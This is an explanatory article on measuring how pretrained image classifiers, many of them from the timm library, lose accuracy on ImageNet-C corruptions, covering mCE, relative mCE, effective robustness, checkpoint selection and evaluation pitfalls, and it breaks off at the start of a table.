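# Which design attributes of image classifiers predict corruption error: evidence from large collections of pretrained models

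## Corruption error, pretrained models and design attributes

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most public classifiers use the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with about 1.3 million training images and a separate validation set for testing. A pretrained classifier is one that someone has already trained on such data and whose weights are published, so anyone can download and run it. Its clean accuracy is the share of validation images it labels correctly, and its clean error is the share it labels incorrectly.

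Images outside benchmarks are often noisy, blurred, foggy or badly compressed. Classifiers lose accuracy on such images, some much more than others. Public collections now hold over a thousand pretrained networks with very different designs, so researchers can test whether any design attributes predict the drop in accuracy. This requires a standard set of corrupted images, an agreed error measure, and a consistent way to describe each network's design.

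### What the timm library holds

A model zoo is a public collection of trained networks. A widely used one for images is Ross Wightman's timm (PyTorch Image Models). Its PyPI page lists architectures from older convolutional networks such as VGG and ResNet to vision transformers and the image encoders of vision-language models such as CLIP. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) scored 1,174 pretrained models from timm in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*.

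According to Hugging Face's *Model Summaries*, some of the weights are the original developers' own files, some Wightman converted from other software frameworks, and some he trained from scratch with the library's script. Two networks in the collection may therefore differ in their training as much as in their design. According to Hugging Face's *Results*, the library's maintainers publish tables of validation results for every model with pretrained weights, so anyone who reruns the models can check their own clean scores against those.

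A timm model name gives the architecture before the dot and the training after it. In `vit_base_patch16_224.augreg_in1k`, the architecture is a vision transformer of "base" size that cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 16-pixel patches, the training recipe is AugReg, and the training data is ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. An architecture can have many checkpoints, or sets of trained weights. Kim and colleagues list five for this same architecture, with clean accuracies from 79.15% to 85.10%. The three best all had earlier training on ImageNet-21k, a larger set of 14 million images.

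### ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C is the standard set of corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images at five severities each, giving 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression).

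Studies don't all group the corruptions the same way. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) counts brightness as a digital corruption, so a "weather" average may cover four corruptions in one study and only three in another.

Code generates the corruptions in ImageNet-C with some randomness, so no two images get the same fog. Every network is tested on the same kinds of corruption, whereas an adversarial attacker tailors a small distortion to one particular network. ImageNet-C thus measures average behaviour under ordinary bad conditions, not the worst case. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG damage.

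Hendrycks and Dietterich specify that networks should not be trained on the benchmark's 15 test corruptions. They allow other distortions and ordinary augmentation such as cropping and mirroring, and they supply four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. A model zoo cannot enforce this rule, so whoever evaluates the checkpoints has to find out what each training recipe contained.

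### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, the 2012 convolutional network that serves as the baseline, has a clean error of 43.5%. Averaged over the five severities, its error is 56.5% under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise. A plain average over corruptions would mix these very different scales, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's error first. Write $e_f(c,s)$ for the share of images that network $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $e_A(c,s)$ for AlexNet's share. The corruption error is

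$$\text{CE}_f(c) = \frac{e_f(c,1) + e_f(c,2) + \dots + e_f(c,5)}{e_A(c,1) + e_A(c,2) + \dots + e_A(c,5)}$$

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 values. Authors usually print it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. The choice of AlexNet has no deeper meaning; any baseline would do.

A low mCE can come from two quite different places. A network may hold up well under corruption, or it may simply start from a low clean error and then fall just as far as any other. The relative corruption error isolates the fall:

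$$\text{Relative CE}_f(c) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left[e_f(c,s) - e_f(\text{clean})\right]}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left[e_A(c,s) - e_A(\text{clean})\right]}$$

Its average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

This example uses a benchmark with two corruptions. All the errors are in per cent and are invented, including AlexNet's.

| Invented data | Clean | Sev. 1 | Sev. 2 | Sev. 3 | Sev. 4 | Sev. 5 | Sum of 1–5 |
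|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, noise | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 250 |
| AlexNet, noise | 40 | 65 | 75 | 80 | 88 | 92 | 400 |
| Network, fog | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 175 |
| AlexNet, fog | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |

The corruption error is 250/400 = 62.5% for noise and 175/350 = 50% for fog, and the mCE is their mean, 56.25%. The relative version subtracts the clean error once per severity, which removes 100 from each of the network's sums and 200 from each of AlexNet's. The relative corruption error is then 150/200 = 75% for noise and 75/150 = 50% for fog, so the relative mCE is 62.5%.

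If the network's clean error were 10% instead of 20%, with every corrupted error unchanged, the mCE would stay at 56.25%. The relative mCE would rise to 91.7%, although the network would do no worse on any image. A paper may therefore report a poor relative mCE for a family of networks only because their gains on clean images do not carry over to corrupted ones.

Hendrycks and Dietterich printed the formula for relative corruption error without the inner brackets, which leaves unclear whether to subtract the clean error at each of the five severities or only once. Their results show that they subtracted it at each severity. On JPEG compression, AlexNet averages 60.7% error and SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, has a corruption error of 134%, so SqueezeNet averages about 81.3% error. Subtracting the clean errors (41.8% for SqueezeNet and 43.5% for AlexNet) at every severity gives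 39.5/17.2, or about 230%, and the published figure is 229%. Subtracting them only once from the sums would give about 140%. Wang and colleagues print the formula with the brackets.

### The design attributes

A design attribute is a property of the architecture that a researcher can record for every network in the collection. Four networks serve as examples. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network of the type introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), in which each block of layers learns a correction to its input. ViT-B/16 is the base-size vision transformer from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) and has 86 million parameters. Swin is a later transformer that works in stages, and ConvNeXt is a later convolutional network.

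Depth is the number of layers the signal passes through in sequence. ResNet-50 has 50 and ViT-B/16 has 12, but these counts are not directly comparable because each transformer layer contains a self-attention block followed by a small two-layer network. Width is the number of features a network keeps for each image position. It is 768 throughout ViT-B/16, but ResNet-50 starts with 64 channels and widens in later layers, so giving it a single width requires a convention.

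The token mixer is the operation that passes information between positions in the image. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt use convolution, which combines each position with its neighbours and applies the same weights everywhere. ViT-B/16 uses self-attention, which lets every position take in information from every other, with weights that depend on the image's content. Swin restricts self-attention to local windows. Other networks in the collection mix by pooling, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) or state-space layers.

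Hierarchical networks, such as ResNet-50, Swin and ConvNeXt, lower their spatial resolution in stages. Most networks in timm end with a grid 32 times coarser than the input, or 7 by 7 positions for a 224-pixel image. A plain vision transformer keeps its resolution constant. ViT-B/16 splits the same image into 14 by 14 patches and keeps all 196 to the last layer.

The stem is the first part of the network, which turns pixels into features. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes ResNet-50's stem as a 7×7 convolution that moves two pixels at a time, followed by max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. Together they cut height and width by a factor of four. In a vision transformer, the stem is the patch embedding, a linear projection that turns each square of pixels into one vector. The patch size is the side length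 of that square, which is 16 pixels for ViT-B/16. Because the projection works like a convolution whose kernel is one patch wide, Kim and colleagues treat patch size and stem kernel size as the same attribute, with a value of 7 for ResNet-50 and 16 for ViT-B/16.

Normalization layers rescale features to keep their range stable. ResNet-50 uses batch normalization, which relies on statistics from a whole batch of training images. ViT-B/16 and Swin use layer normalization, which relies only on the features of a single image. ConvNeXt does too, as the changelog in PyPI's *(Unofficial) PyTorch Image Models* shows. Model names can hide such differences. Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced batch normalization with group normalization in their baseline ResNets and still called them ResNets (with "BiT" in brackets). Reading attributes from the code is therefore safer than inferring them from a model's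 name.

These attributes tend to occur together. A plain vision transformer has self-attention, layer normalization, a patch stem and constant width, while a classic ResNet has none of the four. If a sample contained only these two kinds of network, no analysis could tell which attribute mattered. Networks such as Swin, which combines attention with a hierarchy, and ConvNeXt, which combines convolution with layer normalization, are therefore useful for separating the attributes' effects.

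### From AlexNet to ResNet, and past it

The first comparison of architectures on ImageNet-C came with the benchmark itself, before vision transformers existed. Hendrycks and Dietterich scored a series of convolutional networks, and for most of them they gave both versions of the measure:

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
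| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter. The relative mCE was 100 for AlexNet, rose above 120 with the VGG networks and fell to 105 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 was far more accurate than AlexNet on corrupted images, but it lost slightly more accuracy between clean and corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains in corruption robustness up to that point were "mostly explained by accuracy improvements".

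They also remarked that networks with similar clean error had fairly similar corruption errors, but this holds only loosely. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are within a point of each other in clean error but almost nine points apart in mCE.

The bottom four rows are networks that use what the paper calls feature aggregation. DenseNets feed each layer the outputs of many earlier ones, and ResNeXts run many parallel paths inside each block. DenseNet-121 is worse than ResNet-50 on clean images but better on corrupted ones, so clean accuracy cannot explain its advantage. The same is true of two multiscale networks, which carry features at several resolutions side by side. Multigrid and MSDNet both had 24.6% clean error and reached an mCE of 73.3% and 73.6%, against 76.7% for ResNet-50, which was slightly more accurate on clean images. Multigrid's advantage was clearest on noise. The paper suggests that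 processing coarse features alongside fine ones helps to suppress pixel noise, which is plausible, but it does not test this separately.

The larger DenseNet and the larger ResNeXt also had lower clean error and lower mCE than their smaller versions. CondenseNet, a slimmed-down relative of DenseNet, had a clean error of 26.3% and an mCE of 80.8%, and a still sparser version did worse on both.

It is hard to tell from some fifteen networks how much of this is due to architecture. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, for example, differ in several attributes at once. VGG-19 with and without batch normalization comes closest to isolating one attribute. The version with batch normalization had an mCE 7.3 points lower, but its clean error was lower too, so an unknown part of the gain may reflect better accuracy in general. Training has an effect of similar size. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adding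 artistically restyled copies of the ImageNet images to ResNet-50's training set lowered its mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%, a bigger improvement than either multiscale design brought, with no change in architecture.

An attribute can therefore look like a predictor of low corruption error merely because accurate or better-trained networks tend to have it. Even if corrupted accuracy mostly follows clean accuracy, DenseNet-121 suggests that a network's token mixer, depth or normalization might help predict its corrupted accuracy once its clean accuracy is known. Settling this requires many more networks, such as the 1,174 of Kim and colleagues or the 326 compared in *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025). It also requires a measure like effective robustness, which is how far a network's corrupted accuracy is above or below what its clean accuracy predicts.

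## Choosing the checkpoints and scoring them the same way

Comparing corruption error across a model zoo starts with choosing which checkpoints to include and how to run the corrupted images through them. Either choice can shift a network's score by several points, as much as many of the design differences the study is meant to detect.

### What ends up in a model zoo

A model zoo contains models that people trained for their own reasons and chose to publish. With unlimited computing power, a researcher would instead train every combination of depth, normalization and token mixer under a single recipe. According to timm's page on PyPI, some model variants in the library have no weights, so they can't be scored.

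People rarely publish weights that do badly on clean ImageNet images, and this selection can create misleading associations. Suppose that a certain token mixer makes networks slightly less accurate. People will mostly publish networks with that mixer when a strong training recipe has made up for the lost accuracy, so the published networks that use it will tend to have strong recipes. If strong recipes also help on corrupted images, the mixer will look robust even if it does nothing to reduce corruption error.

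Clean accuracy has a related bias. OpenI's *Validation and Benchmark Results*, a May 2024 copy of the README for timm's results tables, warns that developers select models on the ImageNet validation set, so it "is not a true test set". ImageNet-C is built from the same images. Tuning on them probably inflates the clean score more than the corrupted one, but the published weights alone are not enough to measure the difference.

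Checkpoints of the same architecture can also differ widely. Kim and colleagues scored the five 224-pixel checkpoints of ViT-B/16 again after adding Gaussian noise to the images:

| Training recipe | Pretraining on ImageNet-21k | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg2 | yes | 85.10 | 74.50 |
| AugReg | yes | 84.53 | 71.19 |
| Original | yes | 81.79 | 60.91 |
| SAM | no | 80.24 | 57.13 |
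| AugReg | no | 79.15 | 62.21 |

The architecture is the same in every row, yet accuracy under noise varies by 17 points. A study that uses one checkpoint per architecture therefore needs a rule for picking it. Picking the most accurate checkpoint trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give the one trained with SAM, an optimizer that seeks flat regions of the loss. That checkpoint has the lowest accuracy under noise of all five.

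Checkpoints of older designs were often trained with older recipes, unless somebody has retrained them. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 76.1% and an mCE of 76.7%. The ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues scored had a clean accuracy of 80.1% and an mCE of 68.0%, almost certainly because its weights come from a newer recipe. This difference reverses the comparison with DenseNet-121, which had a lower mCE than ResNet-50 in the original benchmark but a higher one in Wang and colleagues' results (72.1% against 68.0%). A study that compared a retrained ResNet-50 with an old DenseNet-121 would attribute to architecture a difference that is partly due to the recipe.

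Some families have far more checkpoints than others. The *Model Zoo Summary* of MMClassification, another open library, lists 42 checkpoints for the attention-based family XCiT, 26 for the ConvNeXt V2 paper, 5 for LeViT and 1 for MixMIM. A simple average over attention-based networks would give XCiT 42 times the weight of MixMIM.

Near-duplicates add to the problem. timm's changelog mentions EfficientNet weights that the library gained from a comparison of two optimizers, and small vision transformers retrained for "a small boost over previous runs". Such checkpoints share a design and most of a recipe, so each one adds little new information. A standard approximation from survey statistics gives a sense of the loss. If $n$ checkpoints come in groups of $m$, and the scores within a group have correlation $\rho$, the sample is worth about

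$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent checkpoints for estimating an average. With 1,000 checkpoints in groups of five and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 238. The correlation is invented, but a study that treats every checkpoint as independent will report more certainty than it has.

### Matched subsets or the whole library

Hesse and colleagues assembled 326 public models, but many architectures were missing some variants, such as an adversarially trained version. For each question, they therefore kept only the models available in every configuration under comparison and compared the averages. They allowed minor deviations, such as matching self-supervised DINOv2 networks, which use 14-pixel patches, with supervised counterparts that use 16-pixel patches.

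Matching removes much of the imbalance between families, but it also shrinks the sample and skews it toward popular architectures that several groups have trained, because architectures available in only one configuration drop out. The matched subset also changes from question to question, so averages from different comparisons are not comparable.

Kim and colleagues kept all 1,174 models and gave each a rank difference, its rank under noise minus its rank on clean images, so a negative number means the model moved up under noise. They then looked for pairs whose names differ in one attribute. For example, `vit_base_patch16_224.augreg_in1k` and `vit_base_patch32_224.augreg_in1k` differ only in patch size. The ranks cover the full library, but the evidence about each attribute comes from only a few pairs. The paper's main table of vision transformers has seven pairs that differ only in whether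 the patches are 16 or 32 pixels, and six of them use AugReg recipes.

Ranks also depend on how many models in the collection have similar accuracies. In that table, clean accuracies of 80.71% and 81.39% rank 719th and 644th, a difference of 75 places for 0.68 points. Accuracies of 73.69% and 74.90% rank 1,101st and 1,075th, a difference of only 26 places for 1.21 points. Adding a hundred near-duplicates with accuracies around 81% would change many rank differences but none of the existing models' accuracies, so a study that reports ranks should publish accuracies too.

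### Which scores timm already provides

timm's results tables, as the May 2024 README describes them, do not include ImageNet-C. They cover the ordinary validation set and five others:

- the same validation images with a corrected set of labels
- ImageNetV2, which has 10,000 newly collected images
- ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50,000 sketches and other mostly monochrome pictures
- ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 natural images that fool typical classifiers
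- ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 artistic and other renditions

The library's changelog lists an update to these files in October 2025 but no addition of ImageNet-C since September 2025. Anyone studying common corruptions therefore has to run the models.

The README offers a useful precedent for scoring. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R contain only 200 of the 1,000 classes, so the maintainers compare each score with a clean score on the same 200 classes. The README also describes metadata files that record each model's pretraining dataset and technique. The files omit augmentation and regularization because, according to the maintainer, that information would be hard to collect consistently.

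### Resizing and cropping

Most ImageNet classifiers come with a fixed routine for clean test images, which typically resizes the photograph to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. The ImageNet-C images are already 224 by 224, so applying this routine to them enlarges the picture and cuts off its edges.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, made this mistake. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, announced the correction in May 2022 and noted that it swapped the top two entries. They did not publish the size of the change, but it can be estimated. An older copy of Croce and colleagues' README lacks the notice and so presumably predates the fix, while the RobustBench page on PyPI has the later scores. Seven models appear in both:

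| Model ID | Clean, old (%) | Clean, new (%) | ImageNet-C, old (%) | ImageNet-C, new (%) | Change on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Hendrycks2020Many` | 76.88 | 76.86 | 51.61 | 52.90 | +1.29 |
| `Hendrycks2020AugMix` | 76.98 | 77.34 | 46.91 | 49.33 | +2.42 |
| `Geirhos2018_SIN_IN` | 74.88 | 74.98 | 44.48 | 45.76 | +1.28 |
| `Geirhos2018_SIN_IN_IN` | 77.44 | 77.56 | 40.77 | 42.00 | +1.23 |
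| `Standard_R50` | 76.52 | 76.72 | 38.12 | 39.48 | +1.36 |
| `Geirhos2018_SIN` | 60.24 | 60.08 | 37.95 | 39.92 | +1.97 |
| `Salman2020Do_50_2_Linf` | 68.46 | 68.64 | 34.60 | 36.09 | +1.49 |

All seven rose, by between 1.2 and 2.4 points. These shifts matter to a study of design attributes because they are unequal. The AugMix model's lead over the next model grew from 2.4 to 3.6 points, and the ordinary ResNet-50 (`Standard_R50`) fell behind a network trained only on artistically restyled images (`Geirhos2018_SIN`).

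The old routine kept only the central 77% of each picture's area. The enlargement also mixed neighbouring pixels, which softens noise and adds to blur, so its effect depended on the corruption. Cropping may not account for the whole change. Clean accuracy also changed, by up to 0.36 points, and according to the PyPI page, values can vary with the versions of packages such as torchvision.

The same problem exists in timm. A model's default transform is designed for ordinary photographs, so for many 224-pixel models it would enlarge and crop an ImageNet-C file, just as RobustBench did.

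### Input resolution

Some networks take images larger than 224 pixels. Hugging Face's *timm documentation* lists one EfficientNet-B3 at 300 pixels and a variant at 320 pixels that doesn't crop the image. Networks also differ in interpolation, the method of computing new pixels when an image is resized. Hugging Face lists bicubic interpolation for ResNet-18d and bilinear for SPNASNet-100, both small convolutional networks.

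A researcher can test a network with 384-pixel input either by enlarging the 224-pixel ImageNet-C files or by generating the corruptions again at 384 pixels. With enlarged files, the clean images come from large originals and the corrupted images from small ones, so part of the apparent drop in accuracy is due to missing detail. Shrinking the clean images to 224 pixels and enlarging them again removes this part. If the corruptions are generated at 384 pixels, a five-pixel blur covers a smaller part of the picture and per-pixel noise is easier to average away, so the corruption is no longer as strong as it was at 224 pixels.

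Neither option is right for every question, but one study shouldn't mix them. Kim and colleagues report that input resolution is associated with robustness to noise, and an inconsistent procedure could by itself create or hide such an association.

Using one resolution and one cropping routine for all models is simple and treats them alike, but it penalizes networks trained on larger images. Using each model's recommended settings evaluates the network as its developers intended, but those settings may have been tuned on the validation images. The safest course is to score the models both ways and check whether the conclusions about design attributes agree. Pixel values should always be rescaled with the mean and standard deviation from the checkpoint's own settings, because the weights depend on them.

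### Image subsets and batch statistics

The full ImageNet-C has 75 corrupted versions of each of 50,000 images, or 3.75 million images in total. Testing 1,174 networks on all of them takes 4.4 billion classifications, which is a reason to use a subset. RobustBench's sample code for a related benchmark uses 5,000 images per corruption and severity. Every clean accuracy in the table above is a multiple of 0.02%, as it would be if measured on 5,000 images.

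With 5,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, compared with 0.2 for the full set of 50,000. Averaging over 75 versions of the same pictures helps less than it seems to, because a picture that is hard to recognize in fog is often hard to recognize in snow. Comparisons between networks are more precise if all of them are tested on the same images. If one network is right and the other wrong on 20% of images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.6 points for 5,000 images and 0.2 for 50,000. A 5,000-image subset can therefore detect a five-point difference but not a half-point one. The clean accuracy must come from the same subset.

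Networks with batch normalization usually use feature statistics saved during training, but a researcher can recompute these from the test images. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues did this in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* and lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 62.2% without changing its learned weights. Layer normalization has no saved statistics to replace, so a study that accidentally left this adaptation on would give networks with batch normalization a large advantage.

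### Choosing an average

The mCE divides each corruption's error by AlexNet's, whereas RobustBench averages accuracy directly. Hesse and colleagues divide mean accuracy on ImageNet-C by clean accuracy to get retained accuracy. These measures can rank the same two networks differently.

One percentage point of error under brightness changes adds about 1.6 times as much to the mCE as one point under impulse noise, because the mCE divides each error by AlexNet's, which is 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise. Suppose network P has errors of 30% for brightness and 70% for impulse noise, and network Q has 36% and 63%. Over these two corruptions, Q has the lower average error (49.5% against 50%), but P has the lower mCE (64.5% against 66.0%).

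Grouping the corruptions also changes their weights. Noise accounts for three of the 15 corruptions, so it has a weight of 20% in an average over corruptions but 25% in an average over the four groups.

You can't tell from a single average whether an attribute helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. If an attribute lowers error by 8 points on each of the three noise corruptions, raises it by 6 points on each of the four blurs, and has no effect on the other eight, the gains and losses both total 24 points. The average over all 15 corruptions doesn't change, so a regression on that average would find no effect.

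Such opposite effects are plausible. A first layer that averages neighbouring pixels cancels some of the false detail that noise adds, but on a blurred image it can only remove more of the real detail. Wang and colleagues describe networks whose filters ignore the central pixel and rely on its surroundings. This design makes them robust to noise but not to other corruptions.

Croce and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10-C, a small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C. On 1,000 images with the most severe fog, an ordinarily trained network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Adversarial training still improves accuracy averaged over all corruptions, so the average hides the harm on fog. This effect comes from training rather than architecture, but averaging could hide an architectural effect in the same way.

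Kim and colleagues tested only Gaussian noise. They argue that it approximates the sum of many small disturbances and is common in real cameras, and that including blur or brightness changes makes causes harder to isolate. Testing one corruption makes their results easier to interpret, but it can't show whether a design that resists noise also resists blur.

### Checking against ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC

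An attribute may also predict low error only on the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Some training recipes use augmentations that resemble those corruptions, which can improve the score without making the network robust in general. Two other sets of corrupted validation images help detect this.

ImageNet-C-bar contains ten corruptions that its designers chose to look as different as possible from those in ImageNet-C. Wang and colleagues list six kinds of patterned noise (brown, blue, Perlin, plasma, single-frequency and concentric waves), checkerboards, two types of sparkle and the distortion caused by light passing through water. Few cameras produce such images, so the set tests whether robustness carries over to unfamiliar corruptions.

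The 12 corruptions in ImageNet-3DCC are meant to be realistic. They take account of scene geometry, so blur can affect near and far objects differently. They are two kinds of focus blur, two of motion blur, fog, low light, camera flash, sensor noise, coarse colours, data errors and two forms of video compression. Croce and colleagues added ImageNet-3DCC to their leaderboard partly to test models that may have overfitted to ImageNet-C, though they still sort entries by ImageNet-C score.

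Wang and colleagues scored these convolutional networks on all three sets. Each cell shows the mCE followed by the relative mCE, both in per cent:

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.1 | 68.0 / 98.3 | 68.7 / 98.6 | 61.7 / 85.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 81.9 | 56.7 / 76.9 | 57.6 / 76.2 | 54.0 / 72.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 82.6 | 57.0 / 79.5 | 58.4 / 81.4 | 55.1 / 77.2 |
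| ResNeXt-50 | 79.7 | 69.8 / 99.0 | 72.9 / 106.5 | 66.4 / 94.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 82.2 | 52.9 / 69.8 | 53.5 / 67.8 | 52.7 / 70.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.6 | 72.1 / 93.2 | 76.3 / 102.5 | 68.2 / 85.6 |

The six networks rank in the same order by mCE on every set, which suggests that the ranking does not depend on the details of ImageNet-C. The relative mCE is less stable. On ImageNet-C, DenseNet-121 loses less accuracy than ResNet-50, relative to AlexNet. On ImageNet-C-bar it loses more, and on ImageNet-3DCC the two are almost level. The claim that DenseNet's design limits the damage from corruption would therefore be supported on ImageNet-C but not on the other two sets.

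The table does not show which set is hardest, because AlexNet's errors also differ between sets. For example, ResNet-50 has higher accuracy on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C (47.2% versus 46.4%) but a slightly worse mCE.

### What to report

Other researchers can reuse a study's scores if the paper or its data files give:

- the full name of every checkpoint, the version of the library, and the numerical precision, since timm's changelog warns that some 2026 fixes can alter low-precision outputs
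- the rule for including models, and which models it excluded
- each model's input size, crop, interpolation and pixel normalization, and whether the corrupted images were enlarged or generated again
- the list of test images, with clean accuracy on the same images
- whether batch normalization used its saved statistics
- accuracy for each corruption at each severity, from which anyone can compute any average
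- the formula for the average, including the AlexNet errors if it uses them
- scores on at least one set of corruptions other than ImageNet-C

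## Adjusting for clean accuracy

Because corrupted accuracy mostly follows clean accuracy, it is hard to tell whether a network is robust or merely accurate. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. Network A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a harder one, while network B scores 90% and 76%. B gets more of the harder images right, but its accuracy drops by 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for A.

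Whether A or B is more robust depends on the measure. In the formulas below, $a_0$ is clean accuracy and $a_c$ is corrupted accuracy.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted accuracy | $a_c$ | Which network gets the most corrupted images right? |
| Drop | $a_0 - a_c$ | How many points does the corruption cost? |
| Retained accuracy | $a_c / a_0$ | What share of the clean accuracy is left? |
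| Effective robustness | $a_c - \beta(a_0)$ | Does the network do better than its clean accuracy predicts? |
| Rank difference | $\text{rank}_c - \text{rank}_0$ | Does the network overtake others in the collection? |

Drop, retained accuracy and effective robustness all compare a network's corrupted accuracy with an expected value, but they set that value differently. Comparing drops assumes that all networks should lose the same number of percentage points, and comparing retained accuracies assumes that they should all lose the same share of their clean accuracy.

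Taori and colleagues publish the average accuracy of about 200 models over 38 corruptions, including all those in ImageNet-C. AlexNet keeps 38% of its clean accuracy, ResNet-18 keeps 50% and DenseNet-161 keeps 64%, so the share of accuracy retained still favours more accurate networks. The drop in accuracy can favour very weak ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 falls from 76.1% to 41.6%, while a ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training falls from 47.9% to 23.9%. The adversarially trained network's drop is more than 10 points smaller, but it classifies far fewer corrupted images correctly.

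### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues estimate the expected value from the data. They take only "standard" models, which have no special robustness training and no training data beyond ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They convert both accuracies to logits, $\text{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, and fit a straight line across the models:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(a_0) = k + b\,\text{logit}(a_0)$$

Here $\beta(a_0)$ is the corrupted accuracy that the line predicts for a network with clean accuracy $a_0$. Effective robustness is the actual corrupted accuracy minus this prediction, in percentage points, so a network on the line scores zero. The line's uncertainty is estimated by refitting it on 1,000 random resamples of the models.

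A change to a network can raise its effective robustness while lowering both its clean and its corrupted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the corrupted accuracy with the change minus the corrupted accuracy without it. By their standard, a useful change should have positive effective and relative robustness. The relative robustness of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 above is 23.9 − 41.6, about −18 points. In a matched comparison of design attributes, relative robustness is the difference in corrupted accuracy between the matched models.

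The logit scale corrects for the 100% limit on accuracy, which bends any trend across a wide range of models. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses the probit scale instead, which is the inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ of the normal cumulative distribution function. The choice between the two makes little difference. On ImageNetV2's newly collected images, a line fitted to the untransformed accuracies has an $R^2$ of 0.98, and either transformation raises it to 1.0.

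Miller and colleagues also offer a simple model of why a line appears at all. Suppose that the images of two classes form two round Gaussian clouds, centred at $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, each with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ is then right with probability $\Phi\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$. Now let a corruption multiply the distance between the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$. The number inside $\Phi$ changes by the same factor for every classifier, so

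$$\Phi^{-1}(a_c) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_0)$$

If the centres stay fixed and the spread grows by half, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy falls to 80% and one with 70% falls to 64%. Miller and colleagues also allow the corruption to shift the centres in a random direction, which adds only a small error when the images have many dimensions.

The model also implies that the linear relationship between clean and noisy accuracy should fail when the noise and the images have different covariances. Natural images vary much more in some directions than in others, while Gaussian pixel noise adds the same variation in every direction. Two classifiers with equal clean accuracy can therefore lose very different amounts of accuracy under this noise, depending on how much they rely on the directions where clean images vary little. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy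 predicted accuracy under ordinary Gaussian noise poorly ($R^2$ = 0.44), but the $R^2$ rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

### How well the line fits ImageNet-C

Clean accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 with an $R^2$ of 0.996 across Miller and colleagues' 219 models. This relationship is less consistent for corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, the $R^2$ is 0.990 for fog and 0.940 for brightness, but 0.44 for Gaussian noise.

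ImageNet-C seems to lie in between. Miller and colleagues write in their main text that the relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy is more linear on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C for each corruption, but in their appendix they write that this holds for "many" corruptions. They present the ImageNet-C fits as plots and don't explain why the two benchmarks differ.

The accuracies that Taori and colleagues publish allow a rough check. A logit line through the 18 plain AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks in their table has a slope of 1.38 and an $R^2$ of 0.84. That is a strong trend, but it leaves gaps of several points between networks with almost the same clean accuracy:

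| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Average corrupted accuracy (%) | Predicted by the line (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
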